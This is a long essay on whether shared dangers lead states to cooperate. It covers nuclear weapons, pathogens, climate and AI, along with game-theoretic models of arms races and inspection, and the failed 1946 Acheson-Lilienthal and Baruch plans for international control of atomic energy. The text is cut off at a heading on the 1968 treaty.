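# Dangerous technologies and international cooperation: nuclear weapons, pathogens, climate and AI

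## The argument that a shared danger brings states together

International cooperation on dangerous technologies consists of the treaties, agencies and informal understandings governments use to try to limit harms that none of them can keep out of its own territory. Governments outlawed the use of poison gas in war in 1925, but the present debate began with the atomic bomb in 1945. It has since spread to biological weapons, hazardous laboratory research, pandemics, the ozone layer, the climate and artificial intelligence (AI).

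The same argument appears in discussions of nuclear weapons, pathogens, climate and AI. It holds that a technology that endangers everyone gives even hostile states a reason to accept common rules. Physicists who had helped to build the bomb made this argument to the public within months of Hiroshima. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr put it perhaps most plainly when he wrote that science and technology had "tied the fate of all nations inseparably together" (Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*). But whether a shared danger leads to an agreement depends on several further claims, any of which could be false.

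### Five steps from danger to agreement

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The harm crosses borders. Radioactive dust or a virus reaches countries that had no part in releasing it.
2. No state can protect itself alone, whether by shields, stockpiles or closed frontiers.
3. Leaders perceive this. A danger that physicists grasp and presidents do not will change no policy.
4. Each state values common restraint above the advantage of going ahead. It is not enough that leaders fear the weapon in a rival's hands; they must also be willing to do without it themselves.
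5. States can check whether the others comply, and can answer a breach when they find one.

Scientists can test the claims about harm and defence by measurement and calculation. It is harder to know what leaders perceive and prefer, because they seldom say so candidly and members of the same cabinet often disagree. The chance of detecting cheating depends on the object being hidden, since satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but not a vial.

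The argument works only if all five of its steps hold, so it is less likely to be right than any single step. If, for illustration, each step held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about one case in three.

### The vocabulary of agreements

A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that join it. A state usually joins by first signing the treaty and then ratifying it. Signing declares the government's support and its intention to join, but does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms. The state agrees to be bound when it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, commonly once a fixed number have ratified. It does not bind states that stay outside it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been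 in force since 2021, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

An international regime is the whole set of rules, bodies and habits by which states govern a subject together, whether or not a treaty underlies them. Verification is how parties check that others keep an agreement, using methods that range from satellites to on-site inspections. It is hardest for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or harmful applications, because an inspector may find the same equipment in a plant that complies with the agreement and in one that violates it. Free-riding means enjoying the safety that others' restraint or spending provides without contributing to it.

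### "Should" and "does"

"A shared danger brings states together" can mean that states ought to cooperate or that the danger makes them cooperate. The first claim holds only if the danger is real and some form of cooperation would reduce it without too great a sacrifice. The second requires evidence that governments gave up something they wanted and would have kept if not for the danger. A signed treaty is not enough evidence, because governments also sign treaties that require no sacrifice or that a stronger ally pressed them to sign.

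Advocates easily slide from claiming that a shared danger gives states a reason to cooperate to claiming that they will. In a 1955 speech that Shuman and Harvey used as the epigraph to *Security Without War*, General Douglas MacArthur said that nuclear weapons had taken the abolition of war out of the hands of philosophers and churchmen and made it a practical matter for "the masses whose survival is the issue". MacArthur had identified a stronger motive than conscience, but he had not shown that governments act on it. What is prudent for all states together may not be prudent for each one separately, a difficulty that game theorists have studied at length.

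The opposite mistake is to dismiss the whole argument as moral preaching. The American writer Jonathan Schell had called on all nations to give up violence together. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* objected that redemption is a fit concern for a church and has nothing to do with government policy. This is too quick, since survival is as practical an interest as any. But the objection correctly leaves the burden of proof on those who say that danger will unite states, who need to name a government and what it gave up.

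### The atomic scientists

*The Nation*, an American weekly, used the phrase "One World or None" twelve days after Hiroshima. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) complained that no leader had yet told the simple truth about what the bomb had exposed. President Truman was instead promising to keep the bomb's secret until someone found a way to control it. The phrase became famous the next year, when Masters and Way (1946) collected essays by Bohr, Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others in *One World or None*. The book cost a dollar and sold a hundred thousand copies.

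The argument in *One World or None* drew its strength from two technical claims, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) sums up as no secret and no defence. There was no secret because any advanced country could develop the bomb for itself. Time's review of the book, *World War III Preview*, reported an estimate by the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. On defence, another contributor, the radar expert Louis Ridenour, explained why a good share of attacking bombs would always get through. The physicist Edward Condon added that a saboteur could hide a bomb equivalent to twenty thousand tons of TNT under the counter of a candy store, and that a country trying to guard against this alone would have to become a tighter police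 state than any in history.

The book made a good case that no state could protect itself alone, but it was much weaker on what should follow. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* recounts that Einstein saw "only one way out", a supranational organisation able to make war impossible for any country. Scientists at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site of the bomb project, had already demanded "international control with teeth in it" in November 1945. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government* reports that four of them then wrote to 154 public figures, mainly American and British, for advice on founding a world government. More than a hundred answered. The four knew that states would be unwilling to surrender their sovereignty, and the urgency of the danger was their only means of persuading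 them.

Bohr and Einstein also disagreed about verification. Bohr thought control was impossible without a very open world. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he believed that anything that might threaten the world's security would have to be open to the world. Einstein (1950) put trust first. In *Arms Can Bring No Security*, he gave international control at most a secondary use, as a police measure, and recalled how badly Prohibition had gone. If Bohr was right, a closed state could not join a system of control until it opened up, and in 1950 the Soviet Union showed no sign of doing so.

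The Federation of American Scientists, which published the original book, concedes that the book missed the division of the world into two camps and predicted that deterrence would be far less reliable than it seems to have been. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, let the superpowers live with the danger without having to agree on anything.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

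In 1946, people pictured nuclear war as cities burning in the countries at war. After the hydrogen bomb, fallout from a war between two blocs could also kill people in countries that had taken no side, and perhaps end the human race. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell described this new peril in a BBC broadcast on 23 December 1954, as McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* recounts. The following July he published a joint appeal with Einstein, who had died that spring, and nine other signatories. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) cited a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima and the radioactive dust that had fallen on Japanese fishermen.

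The manifesto argues that only renouncing war would remove the danger, and that this "will demand distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". A ban on the weapons, it says, would collapse once war broke out, because both sides would start making hydrogen bombs at once and a side that alone had them would win. All eleven signatories agreed about the danger, but two added reservations about the terms. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie wanted the limits on sovereignty to be agreed by all and to serve all, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller wanted any reduction of armaments to be balanced.

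Russell and Einstein still thought a weapons agreement worth having as a first step, since it would lessen the fear of surprise attack if each side believed that the other had carried it out sincerely. The manifesto offers no method for producing that belief, and its central sentence expresses only a conditional hope of success: "if the peril is understood, there is hope that they may collectively avert it". Russell and Einstein were fairly confident that the peril would be understood, because they had found that experts' views varied with knowledge and not with politics. But that observation was about experts, and heads of government also have to answer to generals and voters.

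### Later versions

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney draws on the republican tradition in political thought, in which both the absence of government and an unchecked ruler are threats to security. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) applies this outlook to nuclear weapons. Deudney proposes a union rather than the world state that most early one-worlders wanted. The union would forbid its members to keep deployed nuclear weapons, have almost no central armed force and let members withdraw. States would keep the ability to rebuild weapons at hardened sites under mutual monitoring, so a long time would pass between deciding to use them and being able to.

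He also uses physics that the scientists of 1946 did not have. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a large nuclear attack might destroy the attacker even if the victim never fired back. If the climate models are right, this strengthens the claim that no state can protect itself alone, because neither a perfect missile shield nor a perfect first strike would help.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), generalised the argument beyond any particular weapon. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need scarce material and large factories. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, millions of people could have made a bomb, and governments could not have protected themselves merely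 by restraining one another. Each state would have had to watch its own population closely, and one lax state could have undone the work of the rest. This is a weakest-link problem, in which the result depends on the state that does least. Bostrom's thought experiment shows what would follow from such a technology but does not establish that one is coming.

In *Planet in Peril* (2022), the Vanderbilt University historian Michael Bess groups fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI together because each promises great benefits, is hard to control and can grow exponentially. He wants modest pacts now and a federal system of world governance by about 2150, built in small steps as the European Union was. But he finds that earlier efforts fell far short, mainly because every nation kept fending for itself.

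Grouping these dangers together obscures differences in governments' incentives. A natural pandemic gives no government an advantage that it would have to renounce. A coal plant, however, yields power every day while its harm accumulates over decades, and a nuclear arsenal is valuable because rivals fear it. Leaders who readily prefer common restraint in one case may therefore refuse it in another. Bess's timetable for AI has also become dated quickly. In 2022 he expected lost jobs to be probably the worst effect of AI for a decade or two, but few of those who now propose binding limits on AI would assume that much time before worse harms.

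### Arms races, deterrence and the fear of a world state

A government that sees the danger clearly may respond by arming faster. The United States and the Soviet Union understood what the bomb could do, and they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Oppenheimer described the American rule for the atom as "Let us keep ahead." Others saw the immense harm the bomb could do as a reason for coercion. Deudney recalls that the American analyst James Burnham proposed destroying the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb, and then founding a world government. Russell himself had argued, in the days after Hiroshima, for forcing the creation of a world government.

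Deterrence is a harder objection to answer than the previous two, because it offers states some safety from a shared danger without requiring them to give up sovereignty. Critics reply that it has depended on luck. Deudney points to accidents with nuclear weapons and to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which came closer to nuclear use than people knew at the time. Einstein, in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), warned that the United States, with its concentrated industries, would lose greatly from the lack of an agreement once another country had many bombs. Deterrence also cannot work against a virus. These are good reasons not to rely on deterrence, and they support the claim that a shared danger should bring states together. They do not show that it does, because governments may keep relying on deterrence anyway.

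Deudney's best example of a shared danger bringing states together is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who spoke of nuclear weapons much as the atomic scientists had and negotiated deep cuts in them with Ronald Reagan. Deudney sees strong evidence that one-world ideas guided this diplomacy, though he is a partisan of those ideas and grants that historians still dispute why the Cold War ended. Nuclear weapons had also existed for decades before Gorbachev took office in 1985, so the danger alone cannot explain the timing. Much must have depended on who was in office and what they believed.

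Another worry is that an authority strong enough to stop a great power from building a forbidden weapon could itself become a tyranny, with no outside country left to resist it or flee to. The early one-worlders saw this danger, but Deudney judges that none of the checks and balances they devised seemed strong enough to rely on. Condon's point about a police state partly answers the worry, since countries that guard themselves alone may lose their liberty too. Bess replies that national governments would keep most of their work and that only matters such as military security, climate and dangerous technologies would go to a transparent, accountable United Nations. Yet he also wants that body to deal decisively with "rogues, cheaters, or fanatics", which takes a good deal of force. Deudney's union avoids tyranny by keeping the central authority weak, but a member that has decided to cheat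 can leave.

Nobody has resolved that tension, and existing treaties mostly avoid it by leaving enforcement to the members. The cases will show which of the five steps held under such arrangements and which failed. The first is the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

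## Why states that share a danger may still not agree

Governments that all understand a danger may still fail to agree, either because they prefer to go ahead or because they cannot check on one another. Much of the research on this problem uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### A race between two states

Suppose that two rival states can each race to develop a technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit worth 3. A state that races alone gets 5 and leaves its rival with 0. If both race, each gets only 1, since both have paid for the race and neither has won it. Each state that races also adds a probability q of a disaster that would cost both states 20. On average, one racer costs each state 20q and two racers cost each state 40q. One state's expected payoffs are then:

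| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | −20q |
| This state races | 5 − 20q | 1 − 40q |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when q is below 10%, because 5 − 20q then exceeds 3. If the rival races, racing is better only when q is below 5%, because 1 − 40q then exceeds −20q.

When q is below 5%, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At 2%, both race and end up with 0.2 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) calls the lack of a central authority fatal to the collective good when states play this game only once.

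Between 5% and 10%, each state wants to race only if the other holds back. At 7%, a state gets 3.6 if it races alone, −1.4 if it holds back while the other races, and −1.8 if both race. Each state would like to start first and have its rival give way, but if both try this, they get the worst result.

Above 10%, each state does better by holding back whatever its rival does, and neither needs a treaty to stop it.

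Joint restraint gives the two states the largest combined payoff at every value of q, even zero. A greater danger matters because it changes which choice is best for each state separately. In this example, fear alone can lead both states to hold back without an agreement only if each state that races adds at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

Governments also act on their own estimates of q, which may differ. A state that puts q at 2% will race even if its rival puts it at 12%, because it expects 4.6 from racing alone and 3 from joint restraint. The rival holds back, because it expects −2.4 from doing so and −3.8 from joining the race. If the optimistic state knows how high its rival's estimate is, it can count on racing alone. But if the rival's estimate is correct, racing alone is worth only 2.6, less than the 3 from joint restraint. In this game, the understanding of the peril that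 Russell and Einstein hoped for does little good if only one side has it.

### Five kinds of global problem

A race is only one form that a shared danger can take. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, considers global public goods, which are benefits that reach every country if they reach any and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the others. He sorts them by what it takes to supply them:

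- A single best effort needs only one capable state. One successful mission to deflect an asteroid would protect everybody.
- A weakest-link problem is one like eradicating polio, which can return to any country as long as one country fails to stamp it out.
- An aggregate-effort problem depends on the sum of what all states do, as with cutting greenhouse gases.
- Mutual restraint is safety that comes from several states each refraining from something they could do, such as building nuclear weapons.
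- Coordination means settling on a common standard, such as the system of international time. Once most countries use it, the rest have every reason to follow.

Part of the idea dates to the early 1980s, when the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished goods that need everyone's combined effort from goods that one party can supply, according to the Richmond Fed.

Problems that one country can solve alone look easiest. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, published in Resources, argues that a single country would have reason to pay for deflecting a giant asteroid by itself. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, is less optimistic, because the leaders of each capable state would rather another state paid. That temptation is weak when the alternative is extinction and stronger when the threat is smaller. Weakest-link problems, in which everyone's safety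 depends on the state that does least, give rich states a selfish reason to help failing ones, and Barrett suggests that a stable community of states might itself count as a public good. When the result depends on the combined effort of all states, each is tempted to free-ride. Mutual restraint is more frightening than any of these, because a state that holds back alone may be at the mercy of one that did not.

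Problems of the same type can have different outcomes. Protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change both depend on aggregate effort, yet governments wrote very different treaties for them, and Anomaly complains that Barrett does not explain why. He also objects when Barrett treats bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods. It is unclear how many people have an informed opinion about these techniques, and Anomaly thinks the idea of a public good works best for outcomes everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Any proposal for mutual restraint faces a similar difficulty, because states that disagree about whether a technology is dangerous do not yet have a common problem to solve.

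### What inspection gives away

Real rivals usually face each other more than once, which makes agreement easier. Suppose that the two racing states, with q at 2%, agree to hold back and to answer any cheating they detect with one round in which both race. A state that cheats gets 4.6 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 1.6. If it is caught, it gets 0.2 instead of 3 in the next round, a loss of 2.8. If the states care about the next round as much as the present one, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about 57%. If each state can see what the other is doing, the agreement can hold even when they don't trust each other or much fear the disaster.

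The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments resist inspection because of the transparency-security tradeoff: inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to make the inspected state vulnerable. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state can dispel that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. Inspectors also cost very little compared with armed forces, which consumed about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016.

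Their model has a state that may arm and a watcher that wants to prevent it. In each round, the watcher either starts a damaging conflict, which can represent war, sanctions or counter-arming, or offers a division of whatever the two dispute. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and everyone learns of a success. Monitoring detects an attempt with probability τ, which is higher if the state is open. But openness can improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict and worsen those of the state it inspects.

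Without a deal, the state arms and stays closed to inspectors. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that it stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the watching state expects anyway. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence of a secret weapons programme.

A deal can deter cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two sides save under the deal by avoiding arming or conflict, G is how much better off the cheat would be with its new weapons than under punishment, and δ is the weight states give to the next round. The bracket is the chance that the watcher finds out, either because the attempt succeeds or because monitoring catches one that fails. Suppose S is 3, G is 10, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. If an attempt succeeds one time in ten, monitoring has to detect at least 22% of attempts. If it succeeds one time in five,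 the minimum rises to 54%, so weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer monitoring.

This sets a minimum level of transparency. There is also a maximum, because an inspecting state that learns too much would rather exploit its advantage than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only between the two levels. When the maximum is below the minimum, any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the inspecting state is too dangerous for the inspected one. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because a state that cheated under perfect monitoring would gain no head start that it could not have had without the deal.

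The width of the range depends on the weapon and the country. Inspectors need to visit a few large plants to enforce a ban on making plutonium or enriched uranium, but they might have to search many military bases to enforce a ban on turning that material into bombs. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has fewer secrets to lose than one whose army runs the factories.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

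After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it feared what else the inspectors might learn. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work were also his homes. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials generally took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. They could not tell from a distance whether they were right, because Iraq had deceived them before,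 hiding most of its biological programme for years after the war.

The episode is good evidence for the tradeoff but does not quite fit the model, in which both sides know how much inspection would endanger the inspected state. Washington largely failed to see that danger. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the United States would not have invaded in 2003 without the tradeoff. That is harder to accept, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to invade.

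Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships by treaty without inspections. Such ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly and a factory that built commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this, as Allied supervision of Germany after 1918 had shown, but Britain would not accept it at home. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The model leaves out this problem of hiding weakness from a friend, because it includes only one watcher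 and one suspect.

The United States and the Soviet Union knew the tradeoff between inspection and secrecy well. In a 1951 report, the CIA weighed which side would learn more from inspecting the other. It recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though nothing else could assure Soviet compliance. In the early 1980s, American negotiators nevertheless proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile and hard to track by satellite. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either. The two governments reached agreement in 1987, after the Americans suggested closely inspecting a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving it without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile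 decided that their generals were covering up waste and incompetence more than military secrets. This changed their view of the risk of inspection, so the range in which a deal is possible depends partly on who judges that risk.

These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer that the tradeoff caused a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. This is a reasonable guess, but the figure measures only how much the rivals in their cases spent. Governments that dislike an agreement for other reasons can also claim that it would expose their secrets.

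An outside body could ease the tradeoff by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it had complied. After Iraq, though, a suspicious government might well expect spies among the inspectors. Satellites and other sensors let states watch each other without asking permission, but they help only if banned items look different from permitted ones.

### Dual-use technology

Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so being dual-use cannot by itself explain why states limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, instead consider two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what it looks like, whether developers follow the same path for both uses, how states deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. The second is how deeply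 it is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If it is widely used, an inspector checking on one weapon may learn about many others, or about trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Several changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases:

| Civilian and military uses | How embedded | Cases | Main obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Little | 2 | Few | Limits on long-range missiles from the 1970s |
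| Hard to tell apart | Little | 6 | Detecting violations | Inspection of civilian nuclear plants |
| Easy to tell apart | Deeply | 16 | Protecting other secrets | Naval limits without inspectors |
| Hard to tell apart | Deeply | 5 | Both | No limits on cyber weapons |

They call the bottom row a "dead zone", and satellites show how a technology can enter it. Early satellites were few, did specialised work and were easy to identify. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials trusted their own intelligence to spot a violation. In the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks between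 1978 and 1989 failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed to attempt it might reveal too much.

Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But an inspector in a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial know-how, yet in private talks with Washington they raised no wider security concerns.

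The scheme explains a good deal, but the evidence for it is thinner than one would expect from 29 cases. Only two of the cases fall in the most favourable group. States did reach one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, but Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because nobody can properly verify it. The theory is difficult to refute if a missing treaty and a defective one both count as support for it.

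Researchers also disagree about why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 while limits succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the rockets themselves had changed. Military missiles had moved into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on well-known launch sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Satellites and rockets both changed within a few years, so this one comparison cannot show which change mattered more.

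Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, because its purpose would be hidden in software that states would be reluctant to show a rival. They suggest that governments regulate how states use such systems instead of what they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. Their study does not cover components such as microprocessors, so it does not show whether states could verify a limit on the chips that AI needs.

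### Doubt about a rival

None of this explains the timing of agreements, since the weapons and the means of inspection often stay much the same for years before two governments suddenly sign. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including those that victors imposed on the defeated. Vaynman argues that political upheaval makes agreements more likely. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protest makes other governments less sure of what a state will do next.

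Vaynman argues that uncertainty, which most theorists regard as a cause of conflict, can also lead to agreement in two ways. Governments that had relied on a friendly understanding may start to worry that it will not last, so they hedge by writing it down and exchanging some information. Governments that were sure a rival would cheat may begin to think that it might not, so they risk a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring. For example, a state that was 90% sure its rival would cheat and is now only 60% sure still expects cheating, but it may now think a treaty with inspectors is worth trying.

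Vaynman's leading example is the 1987 missile treaty. That September, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

Deudney gives more weight to Gorbachev's beliefs about nuclear weapons. The two explanations are hard to separate in this case because Gorbachev was both a reformer and a new leader. Vaynman's explanation implies that agreements should become more common after a change of leadership, even when the new leader is not a reformer. If she is right, a constant danger may produce no agreement for decades and then contribute to one when a rival state's politics change.

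### Too early and too late

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that timing also works against agreement. When a technology is new, states do not know what it will do, and a few of them hold most of the capacity to use it. Those few want freedom to exploit it, while the rest want protection from its risks or a share of its benefits. This creates a severe collective action problem, in which states fail to secure something that would benefit them jointly, and they settle for declarations and guidelines. Binding rules become easier to agree as knowledge and capacity spread, but by then industries, ministries and habits have formed around the technology, which Rabitz calls lock-in. The early guidelines add to lock-in because later negotiators build on them, so the rules become binding with little change in their content.

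Rabitz means uncertainty about the technology itself, which can leave governments as far apart as the states that put q at 2% and 12%. Vaynman thinks uncertainty can help by raising hopes of cooperation, but she means uncertainty about a rival's intentions.

Rabitz illustrates the early stage with synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. A few industrialised countries and China dominate the research. International bodies have produced mostly non-binding guidance, such as the World Health Organization's guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Poorer countries have asked for technology transfer, a share of the benefits or protection from risks, while the United States has resisted rules that would burden its companies.

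Rabitz's example of the late stage is nuclear power safety. By 2024 reactors were running in 32 countries, and safety rules had multiplied. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led within a year to treaties on notification and assistance after an accident, and in 1994 governments adopted a Convention on Nuclear Safety. But these treaties largely made existing guidelines binding, and the 1994 convention has only weak provisions for reporting and review. Rabitz reasons that lock-in must be strong if even Chernobyl could not make governments start over.

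The cases fit the theory less well than he suggests. Synthetic biology shows a technology in its early stage and nuclear safety mainly one in its late stage, so neither follows the whole course he describes. Both cases also depend on a judgement about what states would have agreed to under other conditions. Governments may dislike letting foreigners judge their power stations, and they could have disliked it just as much in 1955. Nuclear power also had early binding treaties, in 1960 and 1963, although these covered liability for accidents, not prevention.

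The Outer Space Treaty is a clearer exception, since states accepted a binding ban only ten years after the first satellite. Capacity in space was then extremely concentrated, but the two states that held it were rivals with reason to fear each other, and two states can reach an agreement more easily than a hundred can. The later failure to ban anti-satellite weapons fits Rabitz's account better, though the difficulty of inspection explains it at least as well.

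Lock-in does not always prevent agreement. The 1987 missile treaty abolished a whole class of weapons that both superpowers had built and deployed. Governments also curbed ozone-destroying chemicals that industry had used for decades, which Anomaly explains by the fact that effective substitutes were fairly cheap. Rabitz describes lock-in as only a tendency, and allows that states can sometimes overcome it by trading concessions on unrelated issues.

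## The 1946 plan for atomic energy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments had an unusually good chance to make rules for atomic energy early. At the start of 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs, no other country had any, and no power companies or ministries had yet formed around the technology. The American government drafted a plan for international control within months, but it had stalled by the end of the year. In 1968 governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is still in force and requires much less of the states that had the bomb than the 1946 plan would have.

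### An authority to own the dangerous plants

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, so uranium for a bomb must go through an enrichment plant, which raises that share. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. Mines, enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants make up the nuclear fuel cycle, and nearly all of it has both civilian and military uses.

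In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy. Acheson brought in five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company. Their plan, published as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants did not trust a ban policed only by inspectors, because if governments could lawfully run enrichment plants, an inspector would have to prove that a plant had an unlawful purpose. Forbidding governments to run such plants would make the discovery of a government-run plant enough to prove a violation.

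They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that made bomb material. Oppenheimer thought of controlling the mines, according to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Governments could still get licences for safer work, such as medical research. The Authority would also do its own research, because able scientists would soon tire of doing only police work, and inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a new route to the bomb. Its plants would be spread across many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its own soil would alarm the others without gaining a monopoly.

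Under the plan, the United States would lose its lead. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admits that American knowledge and some American plants would have to pass to the new agency. But the consultants expected the American monopoly to end anyway, and thought the plan would only hasten this. They were too hopeful in thinking that plants could "denature" bomb material, making it useless for weapons but still good as fuel. Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium does this fairly well, but no one has found an equally good way to make plutonium useless for weapons.

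### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch did so on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto them. Acheson thought this pointless, since no vote could stop a great power that was ready to fight.

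The consultants had expected the United States to keep making bombs for a while and had left the timetable to negotiation. But Baruch said that the country would stop production and dispose of its bombs only after the whole system of control and punishment was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty under which disarmament would come before controls. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, and states would destroy their existing bombs within three months. Committees would work out methods of supervision. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. A year later the Soviet government offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but it never accepted international ownership.

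On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet physicists had started up their first reactor five days before the commission voted.

### Why the plan failed

Historians disagree about how much the order of events mattered. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its uranium while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet factories were doing. Smaller steps, taken in turn, would have shortened the time each side was vulnerable, but American engineers would still have had the advantage of knowing how to build a bomb if the agreement collapsed.

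*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) stresses the Soviet refusal to accept strict monitoring and sanctions. The transparency-security tradeoff helps explain this refusal, since a survey of Soviet mines and heavy industry would have given the United States a list of bombing targets. But fear of inspection cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet government disliked international ownership even when it was willing to discuss inspection.

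The two sides plainly distrusted each other. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. In August Congress passed a law that stopped American officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The same Congress seems unlikely to have given those secrets to an agency with Soviet members.

I think the best explanation for the Soviet refusal is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and any effective plan would have stopped it. Nobody can be sure that he would have refused a more generous offer, because Washington never made one. But the American government wanted to keep its bombs until it felt safe, and the Soviet government wanted its own. The argument from shared danger failed at its fourth step because neither government valued common restraint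 more than having its own weapon.

### The bargain of 1968

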